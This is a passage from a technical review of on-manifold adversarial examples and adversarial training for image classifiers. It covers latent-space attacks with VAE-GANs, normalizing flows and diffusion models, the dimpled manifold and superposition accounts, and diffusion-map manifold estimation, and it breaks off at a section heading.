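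This is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must leave the manifold, but it is weak evidence about photographs. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the attacker loses only one direction by staying on it. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors. If the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the effect should be much weaker for them. For a 1% error rate in 20 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.5, which is half the sphere's radius.

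Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether their bound could explain why networks are vulnerable on MNIST. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and lay 6.59 away from a typical digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so it was much more fragile than its error rate required.

### On-manifold attacks on adversarially trained networks

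Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found many errors on approximate manifolds of real images. They first used generators that produce images of a chosen class from a code, and attacked by changing the code. Adversarial training against pixel attacks gave little protection:

| Data set | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network on unaltered images | Under the pixel attack | Under the generator attack |
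|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

The two attacks are not equally strong, because the generator attack limits the change to the latent code but not to the pixels, and a small change in the code can alter the whole image. The generator may also produce images off the true manifold. Xiao and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 generator gave blurred images after small changes to the code, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs might fail on blurred ones even without an attack. Choosing the class in advance does not guarantee that the image belongs to it, since a generator conditioned on the class 4 can produce something closer to a 9.

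Their second method does limit the pixel change. For each class, they computed the directions in which the training images vary most and least, and let the attacker change an image only along a chosen set of them. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 12% of images correctly when the attacker used the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% when it used the 500 of least variation. When the attacker could use any direction, accuracy was about 5%.

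This comparison is fairer, but 500 directions are far more than most estimates of a class manifold's dimension. Most of the 500 probably lead off the true manifold, so the experiment compares common kinds of variation with rare ones. It shows that a classifier can be at least as fragile, per direction, to the common kinds as to the rare ones. This is compatible with Shamir and colleagues' measurements, in which the attack on MNIST and ImageNet had a larger tangent part than a random direction would.

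Xiao and colleagues' theory also predicts that regular attacks leave the manifold. They model each class as a normal distribution and use a loss that is high for improbable inputs. Starting from the class mean, a step of length s in a direction with variance λ raises this loss by s²/(2λ), so the same step raises it 400 times as much where the variance is 0.01 as where it is 4. An attacker who can change the pixels only by a fixed amount therefore chooses low-variance directions, which lead off the manifold, and adversarial training then prepares the network mainly for such steps.

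The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Stutz and colleagues measured where adversarial examples lie when only the pixel budget limits the attack, whereas Gilmer and Xiao and their colleagues tested whether an attack confined to the manifold can still succeed. Both findings can be true of the same network. The remaining disagreement is over how common on-manifold errors are. Kindermans and Staats found few with a known manifold and abundant data. Xiao and colleagues found many, but they had much less data and used learned manifolds, which may have caused some of the errors.

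### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose an explanation of why errors lie so close to the manifold. They picture the images as a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with red and blue patches for the two classes arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a small network on such data, the decision boundary was almost horizontal, rather than the vertical walls between patches that one might expect. It stayed close to the sheet everywhere, passing just below the red patches and just above the blue ones. They call these shallow bulges dimples.

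They divide training into two phases. In the first, the boundary starts at a random position, for instance well above part of the sheet, so that all the points there fall on the same side. The red points are then on the wrong side, and training pulls the boundary down towards them. Similar corrections elsewhere bring the whole boundary close to the sheet. In the second, slower phase, training bends the boundary to the correct side of each patch.

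A simple formula shows why this produces adversarial examples. Let u be a position on the sheet and h the height above it, and suppose the classifier's output is

$$f(u,h) = g(u) + c\,h$$

with a positive output meaning red. On the sheet, h is 0 and only g matters. Suppose g is 1 on the red patches and −1 on the blue ones, and c is 20. The boundary is where f equals 0, which is at a height of −0.05 under the red patches and 0.05 over the blue ones. A vertical move of slightly more than 0.05 therefore changes the predicted class of any point, while a horizontal attack has to go all the way to the next patch. The vertical move also looks nothing like the other class, which would explain why adversarial perturbations resemble noise.

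Under this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. In the example, the network has to reduce c below 5 or increase g to resist vertical moves of up to 0.2. Shamir and colleagues argue that deeper dimples force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring patches, so it may miss small clusters of images, and clean accuracy falls.

The explanation is weak on why c should be large. In the formula, the loss on the training images depends only on g, so a large c does not reduce it. Shamir and colleagues say that steep vertical gradients make training easier, but they support this with an intuitive argument and experiments, not a proof.

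The experiments in two and three dimensions are good evidence, because a random direction in so few dimensions would not be nearly perpendicular to the data. The evidence from real images is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the two phases. But on two of the three image collections, the attack directions were no closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why one adversarial example often fools several different networks.

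### Fragile features and superposition

Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence that adversarial perturbations change fragile but predictive features is a 2019 experiment with deliberately wrong labels. In a version with two classes, cats and guacamole, they train a network normally, then use it to alter each photograph slightly so that the network classifies cats as guacamole and guacamole as cats. They then train a second network on only the altered photographs, using the first network's classifications as labels. Every training photograph labeled "cat" looks like guacamole to a person, yet the second network classifies many unaltered cat photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain real information about the classes.

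Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the same result. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε, to the guacamole side. The second network has to put these altered images on its guacamole side, so its boundary passes about ε above them. That is about ε below the original cat images, which therefore fall on the cat side. The same argument applies to the guacamole images with the directions reversed. The second network ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first, even if the perturbations contain no information about real cats.

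The two accounts disagree about whether the perturbed directions matter in real images. A feature can help predict real labels only if it varies among real images, so it cannot be exactly perpendicular to the data manifold. This disagreement is hard to test with an autoencoder, because a short code discards faint patterns, even predictive ones, which would then count as off the manifold. The accounts also differ on whether adversarial training makes the network give up useful features or keep roughly the same boundary with deeper dimples.

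Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explore whether adversarial examples result from how networks store information. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If it has to represent 100 features, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. This normally does little harm because only a few features are active in any one input.

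An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker may change every feature by 0.1. Changing the target alone moves its signal by 0.1. Changing the others as well adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, for a total of 1.1, eleven times as much. Real images rarely activate so many features together, so this account is compatible with adversarial examples lying off the manifold.

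Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these networks superposition and robustness affect each other.

For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the experiments could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which probably means those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks increased the number of active features in the last layer examined from about 126 to 351.

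If superposition is the main cause, training on more realistic examples cannot remove the loss of accuracy that comes with resisting pixel attacks, because a robust network would still have to store fewer features. A larger network could make up for this, which fits Yang and colleagues' results on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 result fits less well, because that network lost accuracy mainly on new images rather than its training images.

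## How does adversarial training in an autoencoder's latent space work?

Gilmer and colleagues kept their adversarial points on the manifold by moving each one back to the radius of its sphere, but no such formula exists for handwriting or photographs. Stutz and colleagues instead train a decoder for each class and let the attacker change only the decoder's input, so the decoder produces every altered image. In his doctoral thesis, Stutz (2022) describes this as extending the sphere experiment from toy to real data. Training on these images raises accuracy on unaltered letters and digits, and a later version with a different generative model raises it on unaltered photographs too.

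### One VAE-GAN per class

The autoencoder in this method is a VAE-GAN, a cross between a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. Besides the encoder and decoder, it has a third network, the discriminator, which estimates how likely an image is to be real rather than decoded. For an image x with code z, the three networks have these losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{enc}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\\
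L_{\text{dec}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1 - \log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))\right]\\
L_{\text{dis}} &= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathrm{dis}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-\mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))\right)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The term with λ is the reconstruction error, the sum of the absolute differences between the original pixels and the decoded ones. It forces the code to keep enough information to redraw the image. Stutz and colleagues set λ to about 3 for most classes.

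The KL term controls how the encoder spreads images over the latent space. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training draws the number at random from that normal distribution. The KL term penalises any difference between this distribution and a standard normal one. For a single number, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1\right)$$

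This penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1. If the encoder placed an image at μ = 2 with a variance of 0.01, the penalty would be 3.8. Without this term, the encoder could scatter the training images far apart with tiny variances, and the decoder would not be trained on the codes in between. An attacker who changed a code slightly would get a meaningless picture. The penalty keeps the codes near zero, and the random draws train the decoder to produce similar images for neighbouring codes.

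The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from decoded ones, while the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This makes the decoded images sharper, because comparing pixels alone penalises slight blur very little.

Stutz and colleagues train a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A decoder trained only on fives should draw a 5 for any ordinary code, so changing the code should alter the digit's slant or width but not which digit it is. The classifier can therefore train on the altered image with the original label. A single model for all classes lacks this safeguard, and using one for adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy on the letters and on EMNIST.

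The safeguard is informal because nobody can compute the most probable label for a handwritten image. Some real fives look almost like sixes, and the decoder for fives may produce images that look slightly more like sixes than those do.

### The attack and the training objective

For an image x with label y, the attack computes the code z = enc_y(x) with the encoder of that class. It then searches for the change ζ to the code that most raises the classifier's loss:

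$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\left(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}_y(z+\zeta),\ y\right)$$

The latent budget η is 0.3, so each number in the code may change by up to 0.3. Within a class, each number has a standard deviation of about 1. If all ten numbers change by the full amount, the code moves a distance of 0.95, about a fifth of the typical distance between the codes of two random images of the class.

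The attack also keeps each number in the altered code within a fixed range, such as −2 to 2. A standard normal variable falls in this range 95% of the time, so the decoder was trained on few codes outside it and may turn them into images that resemble no member of the class. The perturbation budget alone would not prevent this, because a code that starts at the edge of the range could move outside it. For the synthetic letters, the code can be the six numbers for shift, shear, scale and rotation, and limiting their ranges keeps each letter's distortions within those found in the data set.

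The search is the same as PGD, except that the steps change the code. It needs the gradient of the loss with respect to ζ, which follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\zeta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L, \qquad J = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{dec}_y}{\partial z}$$

For an image of 784 pixels and a code of 10 numbers, J has 784 rows and 10 columns. Each column lists how fast every pixel changes as one number in the code increases, so it is a tangent direction of the learned manifold. Multiplying the pixel gradient by J^⊤ takes its dot product with each column. The part of the gradient normal to the manifold is perpendicular to every column, so it contributes nothing to the result.

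Suppose a decoder turns a single number t into the point (cos t, sin t), so the manifold is a circle of radius 1. At t = 0 the point is (1, 0) and the tangent direction is (0, 1). If the gradient in input space is (5, 0.4), the gradient with respect to t is 0.4, and the large first entry has no effect. A step of 0.3 in t moves the point along the circle to about (0.955, 0.296), so the attack needs no separate projection back to the manifold.

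On-manifold adversarial training puts this attack inside the usual min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\left(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}_y(\mathrm{enc}_y(x)+\zeta),\ y\right)\right]$$

This training updates only the classifier's parameters θ, while the encoders and decoders stay fixed. Stutz and colleagues ran the attack for 40 steps and trained the classifier on half unaltered and half adversarial images. Using only adversarial images, or stopping each attack as soon as the classifier erred, made little difference to test error. After training, the classifier runs without the encoders or decoders.

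Despite its similar name, the method in *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses no decoder. It changes pixels and trains the classifier to keep its internal features stable.

### Results on letters, digits and clothing

Stutz and colleagues compared training methods at thirteen training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and trained five networks for each size and method. They used their synthetic letters, the digits of EMNIST, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. Networks trained on few letter images do badly, and the plotted test errors on the letters reach 40% or more. The errors mostly stay below 6% on EMNIST and lie between roughly 10% and 25% on Fashion-MNIST.

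On-manifold adversarial training reduced test error when the attacker searched over the letters' true drawing parameters, and the reduction was largest with few training images. Learned VAE-GANs preserved most of this benefit on the letters and helped clearly on EMNIST, but they hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoded images are less realistic. Random changes to the latent code did not help, so the search for difficult images matters.

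The gains with few training images are less impressive than they look. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, replicated the set-up on Fashion-MNIST and explain that the generative model learns from the full data set even when the classifier gets only part of it. Class-specific generators also need labels, so a classifier trained on 250 images benefits indirectly from many thousands of labelled images that the normally trained classifier never gets. Fashion-MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the comparison there is nearly fair at the largest training-set sizes, and the gain is small. Poorer decoders could explain the small gain equally well.

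### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalisation?

Like an on-manifold adversarial example, an ordinary test error is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong. The only difference is that the adversarial example was found by searching for it. Stutz and colleagues therefore conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization".

To test the claim, they plotted the latent attack's success rate against test error for all their networks. The two rose together on all three data sets. The same was true of fully connected networks on all three data sets, and of two larger convolutional designs on the letters and Fashion-MNIST. The relationship was nearly a straight line for a version of PGD that limits the length of the change, and curved for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different loss. When they made the adversarial examples on one network and tried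 them on another, success rates were much lower and the relationship was weaker.

Larger training sets could produce such a correlation by improving both quantities separately. But the success of pixel attacks stayed about constant while test error fell, so more data does not improve every kind of robustness. Training against the latent attack reduced test error, which is stronger evidence than the correlation because it comes from an intervention.

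Still, "essentially" is too strong. Test error measures how much of the manifold the classifier gets wrong, while on-manifold robustness depends on how much of it lies within reach of an error. Suppose a class manifold is a curve of length 10 and the attacker can move 0.3 along it in either direction. If the errors form one stretch of length 0.1, the classifier gets 1% of images wrong, and another 6% are within reach of an error. If they form ten widely spaced stretches of length 0.01, the test error is still 1%, but about 60% of images are within reach.

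Higher dimensions leave more room for this kind of scatter. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, for example, the attack found errors near typical points although random testing had found none. The drawn curves of Kindermans and Staats had far fewer errors within the attack's reach. Within one data set, test error is therefore a good guide to which network is more robust on the manifold, but it does not measure how robust that network is.

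### Known transformations instead of a learned manifold

If researchers already know some changes that preserve the label, they can search over those directly. Stutz and colleagues call this adversarial transformation training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{t}\ L\left(\theta,\ T(x;t),\ y\right)\right]$$

Here t contains the same kinds of parameters that generate the synthetic letters, such as the rotation angle. T applies the distortions specified by t to the image, and limits on t keep them moderate. T is differentiable, so the attack can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to t. The baseline is ordinary data augmentation, which chooses t at random.

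On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adversarial transformations lowered test error more than random ones did. On Fashion-MNIST, they produced the improvement that the VAE-GANs had not. This is likely because most random distortions are too easy. If only 2% of the allowed distortions of an image fool the network, random augmentation finds one about every fifty draws, while a successful attack finds one each time.

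This result is better evidence for training on difficult but realistic images than the VAE-GAN results, because no generator adds information from extra labelled images. It provides less evidence about the value of learning a manifold. The six transformations cover only part of the variation within a class, since no rotation or shear turns one style of boot into another. People must also decide how far to apply them, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

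Generative models can also learn a single kind of variation that has no simple formula, such as a change of weather in a photograph. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust training in which a generative network models a natural factor of variation in the data. This approach falls between using fixed transformations and learning a manifold for the whole class.

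### Normalizing flows on photographs

Training on generated adversarial examples does not always raise accuracy. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on examples from its own generative method raised clean accuracy, but training on examples from an earlier generative attack by Song and colleagues lowered it by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

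Yüksel and colleagues suspected that the VAE-GAN's weakness was inexact encoding. When it encodes a photograph and decodes the result, the output differs from the original even if the attacker has changed nothing. They replaced the VAE-GAN with a normalizing flow, a network that encodes an image through steps it can reverse exactly.

Most of these steps are coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, leaves the first half alone and uses it to rescale and shift the second:

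$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2\cdot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

Suppose x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, and the layer computes a factor e^s of 2 and a shift t of 1 from x₁. The output is (2, 7). To reverse the step, the flow takes x₁ = 2 from the output, computes the same factor and shift, and obtains x₂ = (7 − 1)/2 = 3. The functions s and t can be large neural networks because the flow never has to invert them. Other reversible layers mix the values between coupling layers, so that every value eventually changes.

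Training adjusts the flow F to make real images as probable as possible, where the probability of an image is

$$p(x) = p_Z\left(F(x)\right)\cdot\left|\det\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

and p_Z is a simple distribution such as a standard normal. The first factor favours codes near zero, and the second stops the flow from simply shrinking every image to zero.

A flow's code has as many numbers as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The flow can therefore reproduce any image, including one with adversarial noise, so the attacker isn't confined to a low-dimensional surface. But the flow changes how far a step of a given size in the code moves the image in each direction. Suppose the data spread along a line with a standard deviation of 1 and across it with one of only 0.01. A flow that turns these data into a standard normal distribution has to stretch the direction across the line by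 a factor of 100. A change of 0.3 in the code then moves a point 0.3 along the line but only 0.003 across it.

This also changes the direction of the attack. In the earlier example of a line, the gradient had a tangent part of 0.4 and a normal part of 5.3. With respect to the code, these become 0.4 and 0.053. After decoding, a step along this gradient moves about 750 times as far along the line as away from it, whereas the pixel attack moved mostly away from the line.

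Yüksel and colleagues took three attack steps of length 0.5 in the latent space and kept the total change within length 1. They also tried random changes to the latent code. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on all of CIFAR-10 or on 5% of its training images, and compared the results with two common data augmentation methods: Cutout, which masks a random square of the image, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

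| Training method | Clean accuracy, 5% of the training images | Clean accuracy, all training images | Accuracy under the latent attack, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with random crops and flips | 64.1% | 95.2% | 58.8% |
| Pixel PGD, budget 0.03 | not given | 86.3% | 36.2% |
| VAE-GAN latent attack | 58.9% | 94.2% | not given |
| Cutout | 66.8% | 96.0% | not given |
| Mixup | 73.4% | 95.9% | not given |
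| Random changes to the flow's code | 70.1% | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial changes to the flow's code | 80.4% | 96.6% | 76.4% |

Pixel-space adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points, while the flow-based version raised it by 1.4. This supports the prediction that adversarial training need not lower accuracy if its examples are realistic. But with the full training set, the flow-based version beats Cutout by only 0.6 points, and random changes to the latent code account for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. The adversarial search matters much more with 5% of the data, where it adds 10.3 points over random changes.

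The last two columns are also relevant to the link with generalisation. Among the four networks that Yüksel and colleagues attacked, those with higher clean accuracy were also more accurate under the latent attack. But the attack raised the normally trained network's error rate nearly ninefold, from 4.8% to 41.2%, compared with about fourfold for Kindermans and Staats's curves. The error rate of the network trained against the attack still rose from 3.4% to 23.6%.

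#### Is exact encoding the reason?

The flow differs from the VAE-GAN in code size and in how well it models images, as well as in encoding them exactly, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of exact encoding. Yüksel and colleagues also ran the VAE-GAN with settings meant for faces, including a code of only 25 numbers, and trained the flow, but not the VAE-GAN, on cropped and flipped images. In a fairer test with 5% of the data and no augmentation for any method, normal training reached 49.8%, the VAE-GAN 49.4% and the adversarial flow method 58.2%. The VAE-GAN was roughly neutral in this test instead of harmful, and the flow still helped. Yüksel and colleagues leave separating the effects of code size, model quality and exact encoding to future work.

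Results on other data sets make the role of the manifold less clear. Normal training on 5% of SVHN, a data set of house numbers, reached 81.2% accuracy. Latent attacks with a flow trained on SVHN itself raised this to 86.9%, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles raised it to 90.5%. If the benefit came from modelling the manifold of house numbers, the SVHN flow should have done at least as well. The CIFAR-10 flow may have learned more general changes, such as shifts in colour and brightness, that suit many kinds of images. It also raised accuracy from 36.4% to 45.0% when training used 10% of CIFAR-100.

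The altered photographs stay fairly realistic by one common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a standard neural network represents them. The latent attack scored 3.65 and pixel PGD scored 23.61, where lower is better. This evidence is only moderately strong, because adversarial noise might also disturb the network used for the measurement.

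A realistic image can also have the wrong label. Yüksel and colleagues used one flow for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so only the limit on the latent change keeps a cat from turning into a dog. The attack changed the most affected colour value by 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes in Yang and colleagues' measurements differ by about 0.22 by the same measure. The latent limit also allows more visible change in some directions than in others. The random changes were about ten times as long in the latent space as the adversarial ones but altered the pixels by a similar total amount, so the attack must find directions in which a small change to the code has a large visible effect. Most labels are probably still correct, because otherwise accuracy would not have risen.

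### Diffusion models as latent spaces

More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. If the steps add no randomness, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, so the noise can serve as the latent code.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, applied this to detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. They fixed the prompt and the generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4) and adjusted the starting noise for up to 100 steps, until the detector classified the generated image as real. They collected six such images for each of 1,000 prompts and added all 6,000 to the training data.

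The task avoids the labelling problem of the other methods because anything Stable Diffusion produces is a generated image, so the label is correct however much the attack changes the noise. The attack sets no explicit limit on that change, although very unusual noise could lead to images that the generator would rarely produce on its own.

The best detector was based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Its average accuracy over test sets from eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. Most of this gain came from the type of adversarial example used in training. Some could have come from retraining some of CLIP's inner layers, which Zhou and colleagues had left fixed in the original detector, but when they retrained the same layers on pixel-space adversarial examples, accuracy reached at most 83.5%.

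The gain was mainly on generators that the detector had not seen in training. Training on realistic adversarial examples raised the average accuracy of a second detector, based on ResNet50, from 70.2% to 74.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test set from 99.3% to 84.1%. Zhou and colleagues think that detectors normally rely on patterns tied to the starting noise, which work well for one generator and poorly for others. If so, the loss resembles the one in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where a robust classifier has to give up features that are predictive but easy to reverse. Even the CLIP detector recognised only 34% of the generated images in Chameleon, a collection of AI-generated images found online.

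Detectors that generalised better to unfamiliar generators were again more robust to the latent attack. The attack succeeded on 75% of prompts against the original CLIP detector, 57% against a version with 84.1% average accuracy, and 25% against the best one. This comparison covers only three detectors, and the ResNet50 result shows that improving this kind of generalisation can worsen the ordinary kind.

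Several 2026 papers develop latent attacks but do not use them for training. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes methods that recover the latent code of a real photograph by running the diffusion process backwards, then apply PGD to that code. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the latent code of the autoencoder that comes with a pretrained diffusion model, which avoids the need to train a generator. Both approaches could make it easier to obtain a learned manifold for photographs, but these general-purpose models do not confine an image to one class.

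A search confined to the latent space also has no more dimensions than the latent code. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) roughly doubles that number by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph. With codes of 100 numbers, the attacker can search up to 200 dimensions. If the two generated images are identical, the photograph is unchanged, so the method avoids the reconstruction error that Yüksel and colleagues blamed for the VAE-GAN's results. However, the altered image may not lie on the generator's manifold.

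## Can on-manifold adversarial examples be computed without an autoencoder?

A latent attack needs a trained network to generate the altered image, so the attacker can search only the surface that this network has learned. On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent, which Mahler and colleagues published in 2024, instead estimates a class manifold from the distances between training images. The estimate gives the manifold's tangent directions and a way to project points back onto it. The method found realistic vehicle images that two classifiers misclassified. Mahler and colleagues did not train a classifier on these images, so their experiments do not show how such training affects accuracy.

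### A graph of similar images

The method builds on diffusion maps, a technique that Coifman and Lafon introduced in 2006. It gives every pair of training images a weight:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{b^2}\right)$$

The weight is 1 for identical images and falls quickly towards 0 once their distance exceeds the bandwidth b. The weights form a graph in which strong links join similar images. Very different images have almost no link, which is useful because their straight-line distance is a poor measure of their distance along a curved manifold.

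The next step divides each image's weights by their sum so that they can be used to compute averages. Any quantity with one value per image can then be smoothed by replacing each value with the weighted average over similar images. If smoothing hardly changes a quantity, that quantity varies slowly along the manifold.

Suppose 360 images are spaced one degree apart around a closed loop, and averaging gives equal weight to each image and its two neighbours. If θ is an image's angle on the loop, cos θ completes one cycle around the loop, and averaging leaves it at 99.99% of its size. cos 90θ completes 90 cycles and shrinks to a third. Quantities that averaging only rescales are called eigenvectors, and the scale factor is the eigenvalue λ. Apart from a constant, the smoothest eigenvectors are cos θ and sin θ, which together give each image's position on the loop. For photographs of a car taken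 from all sides, this position is the camera angle, which the algorithm recovers without angle labels.

As the number of images grows and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate, the manifold's Laplace–Beltrami operator can be recovered from this averaging. The operator determines every distance and angle on the manifold, so in principle a table of similarities between images is enough to reconstruct the geometry.

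### Correcting for uneven density

A single bandwidth works badly if images are crowded in one part of the manifold and sparse in another. Suppose neighbours are 0.1 apart in the crowded part and 1 apart in the sparse part. With b = 0.2, neighbours in the crowded part have a weight of 0.78, but those in the sparse part have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so the algorithm treats each image there as disconnected from the rest. A bandwidth large enough to connect them would blur the differences between images in the crowded part.

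Mahler and colleagues therefore use the conformally invariant diffusion map, which measures distance relative to the local spacing:

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{d(x,\mathrm{kNN}(x))\; d(y,\mathrm{kNN}(y))}}$$

Here d is the ordinary distance and kNN(x) is the k-th nearest training image to x. If the distance to the k-th neighbour is 0.1 in the crowded part and 1 in the sparse part, δ is 1 for neighbours in both, so they get the same weight. The correction stretches lengths on the recovered manifold where images are dense but preserves angles.

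### Returning a point to the manifold

An eigenvector has values only at the training images. A standard formula, the Nyström extension, assigns it a value at any other point x:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j} \hat{k}(x,x_j)\,\phi(x_j)$$

The weights k̂ measure the similarity between x and each training image and sum to 1. The formula averages the eigenvector over the training images near x, then divides by λ to undo the shrinking that averaging causes.

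Mahler and colleagues' new idea was to apply this extension to the pixels. A pixel's brightness is also a quantity with one value per training image, so a combination of eigenvectors can represent it, and the extension can then compute it anywhere. Doing this for all pixels turns any point x into an image:

$$P(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat{x}_\ell\,\phi_\ell(x), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = \sum_i x_i\,\phi_\ell(x_i)$$

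This is the Nyström projection. It leaves points on the manifold almost unchanged and moves other points to roughly the nearest point on it.

For example, if training points evenly cover a circle of radius 1 and the basic kernel has a bandwidth of 0.5, both coordinates are eigenvectors with λ = 0.935. Averaging around the training point (1, 0) gives (0.935, 0), which is inside the circle because the neighbours on both sides lie further left. Dividing by λ restores (1, 0). For the point (1.5, 0), outside the circle, the average is (0.957, 0), and dividing by λ gives the projection (1.02, 0). Projecting again gives (1.002, 0).

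The number of eigenvectors, L, sets how much detail the projection keeps. With L = 20, Mahler and colleagues recovered a smooth circle from noisy points scattered around it, because the projection left out the rapidly varying eigenvectors needed to reproduce the scatter.

The evidence that points go to the nearest place on the manifold is experimental, and Mahler and colleagues call the extension's behaviour away from the data an open research area. In one test, they learned a simple function from points near a circle in the plane. A small neural network, the standard diffusion map and the density-corrected version all did well near the circle. Far from the circle, the network's output was somewhat unpredictable and the standard map had difficulty, while the density-corrected version remained smooth.

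### Tangent directions from the whole data set

The usual way to find tangent directions is local PCA, which finds the directions in which an image's nearest neighbours vary most. Noise can easily make the result wrong. If the neighbours are spread evenly over a stretch of length 0.2, their standard deviation along the manifold is 0.06. If noise across the manifold has a standard deviation of 0.1, the neighbours vary more across the manifold than along it, and local PCA returns a direction that leads off the manifold. A stretch of length 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, which exceeds the noise, but on a circle of radius 1 the tangent turns by 57 degrees over that distance.

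The spectral exterior calculus, which Berry and Giannakis introduced in 2020, avoids choosing a neighbourhood. It looks for vector fields, each of which assigns an arrow to every point of the manifold, and it selects the smoothest ones. The measure of roughness is the Dirichlet energy, which the algorithm minimises relative to the total squared length of the arrows:

$$E(v) = \int |\nabla\times v|^2 + \int (\nabla\cdot v)^2$$

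The first term is large where the arrows swirl, and the second where they spread out or converge. On a circle, arrows of equal length that all point anticlockwise have zero energy. If the arrows pointed anticlockwise on one half and clockwise on the other, they would have to shrink to zero and grow again where the direction changes, so their energy would be above zero.

To compute the energy, the algorithm needs dot products between the gradients of eigenvectors. It gets them from an identity that involves only the Laplace–Beltrami operator Δ:

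$$\nabla f\cdot\nabla g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta f - \Delta(fg)\right)$$

On a circle, Δ is minus the second derivative. For f = g = sin θ, Δf is sin θ and Δ(f²) is −2 cos 2θ, so the right-hand side is sin²θ + cos 2θ. This equals cos²θ, the square of the slope of sin θ. The diffusion map estimates Δ from all the images, so every image contributes to every arrow, and noise in one region affects the arrows less than it affects local PCA.

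Mahler and colleagues compared local PCA with the smoothest vector field on points near a circle whose density and noise varied. Local PCA, run with 20, 40 and 60 neighbours, found the tangent except in the noisy stretch, while the smoothest vector field followed the whole circle. Local PCA did even worse when they placed the circle in four dimensions. This is a convincing illustration, but a circle has only one tangent direction and the comparison is visual.

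The vector fields are perpendicular to each other only on average over the whole manifold, so at a particular image two of them may point in nearly the same direction, or one may be zero. On a sphere, for instance, every smooth tangent vector field is zero somewhere, so two fields cannot provide both tangent directions at every point. A manifold with d dimensions may need up to 2d fields to provide all tangent directions everywhere.

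### The attack

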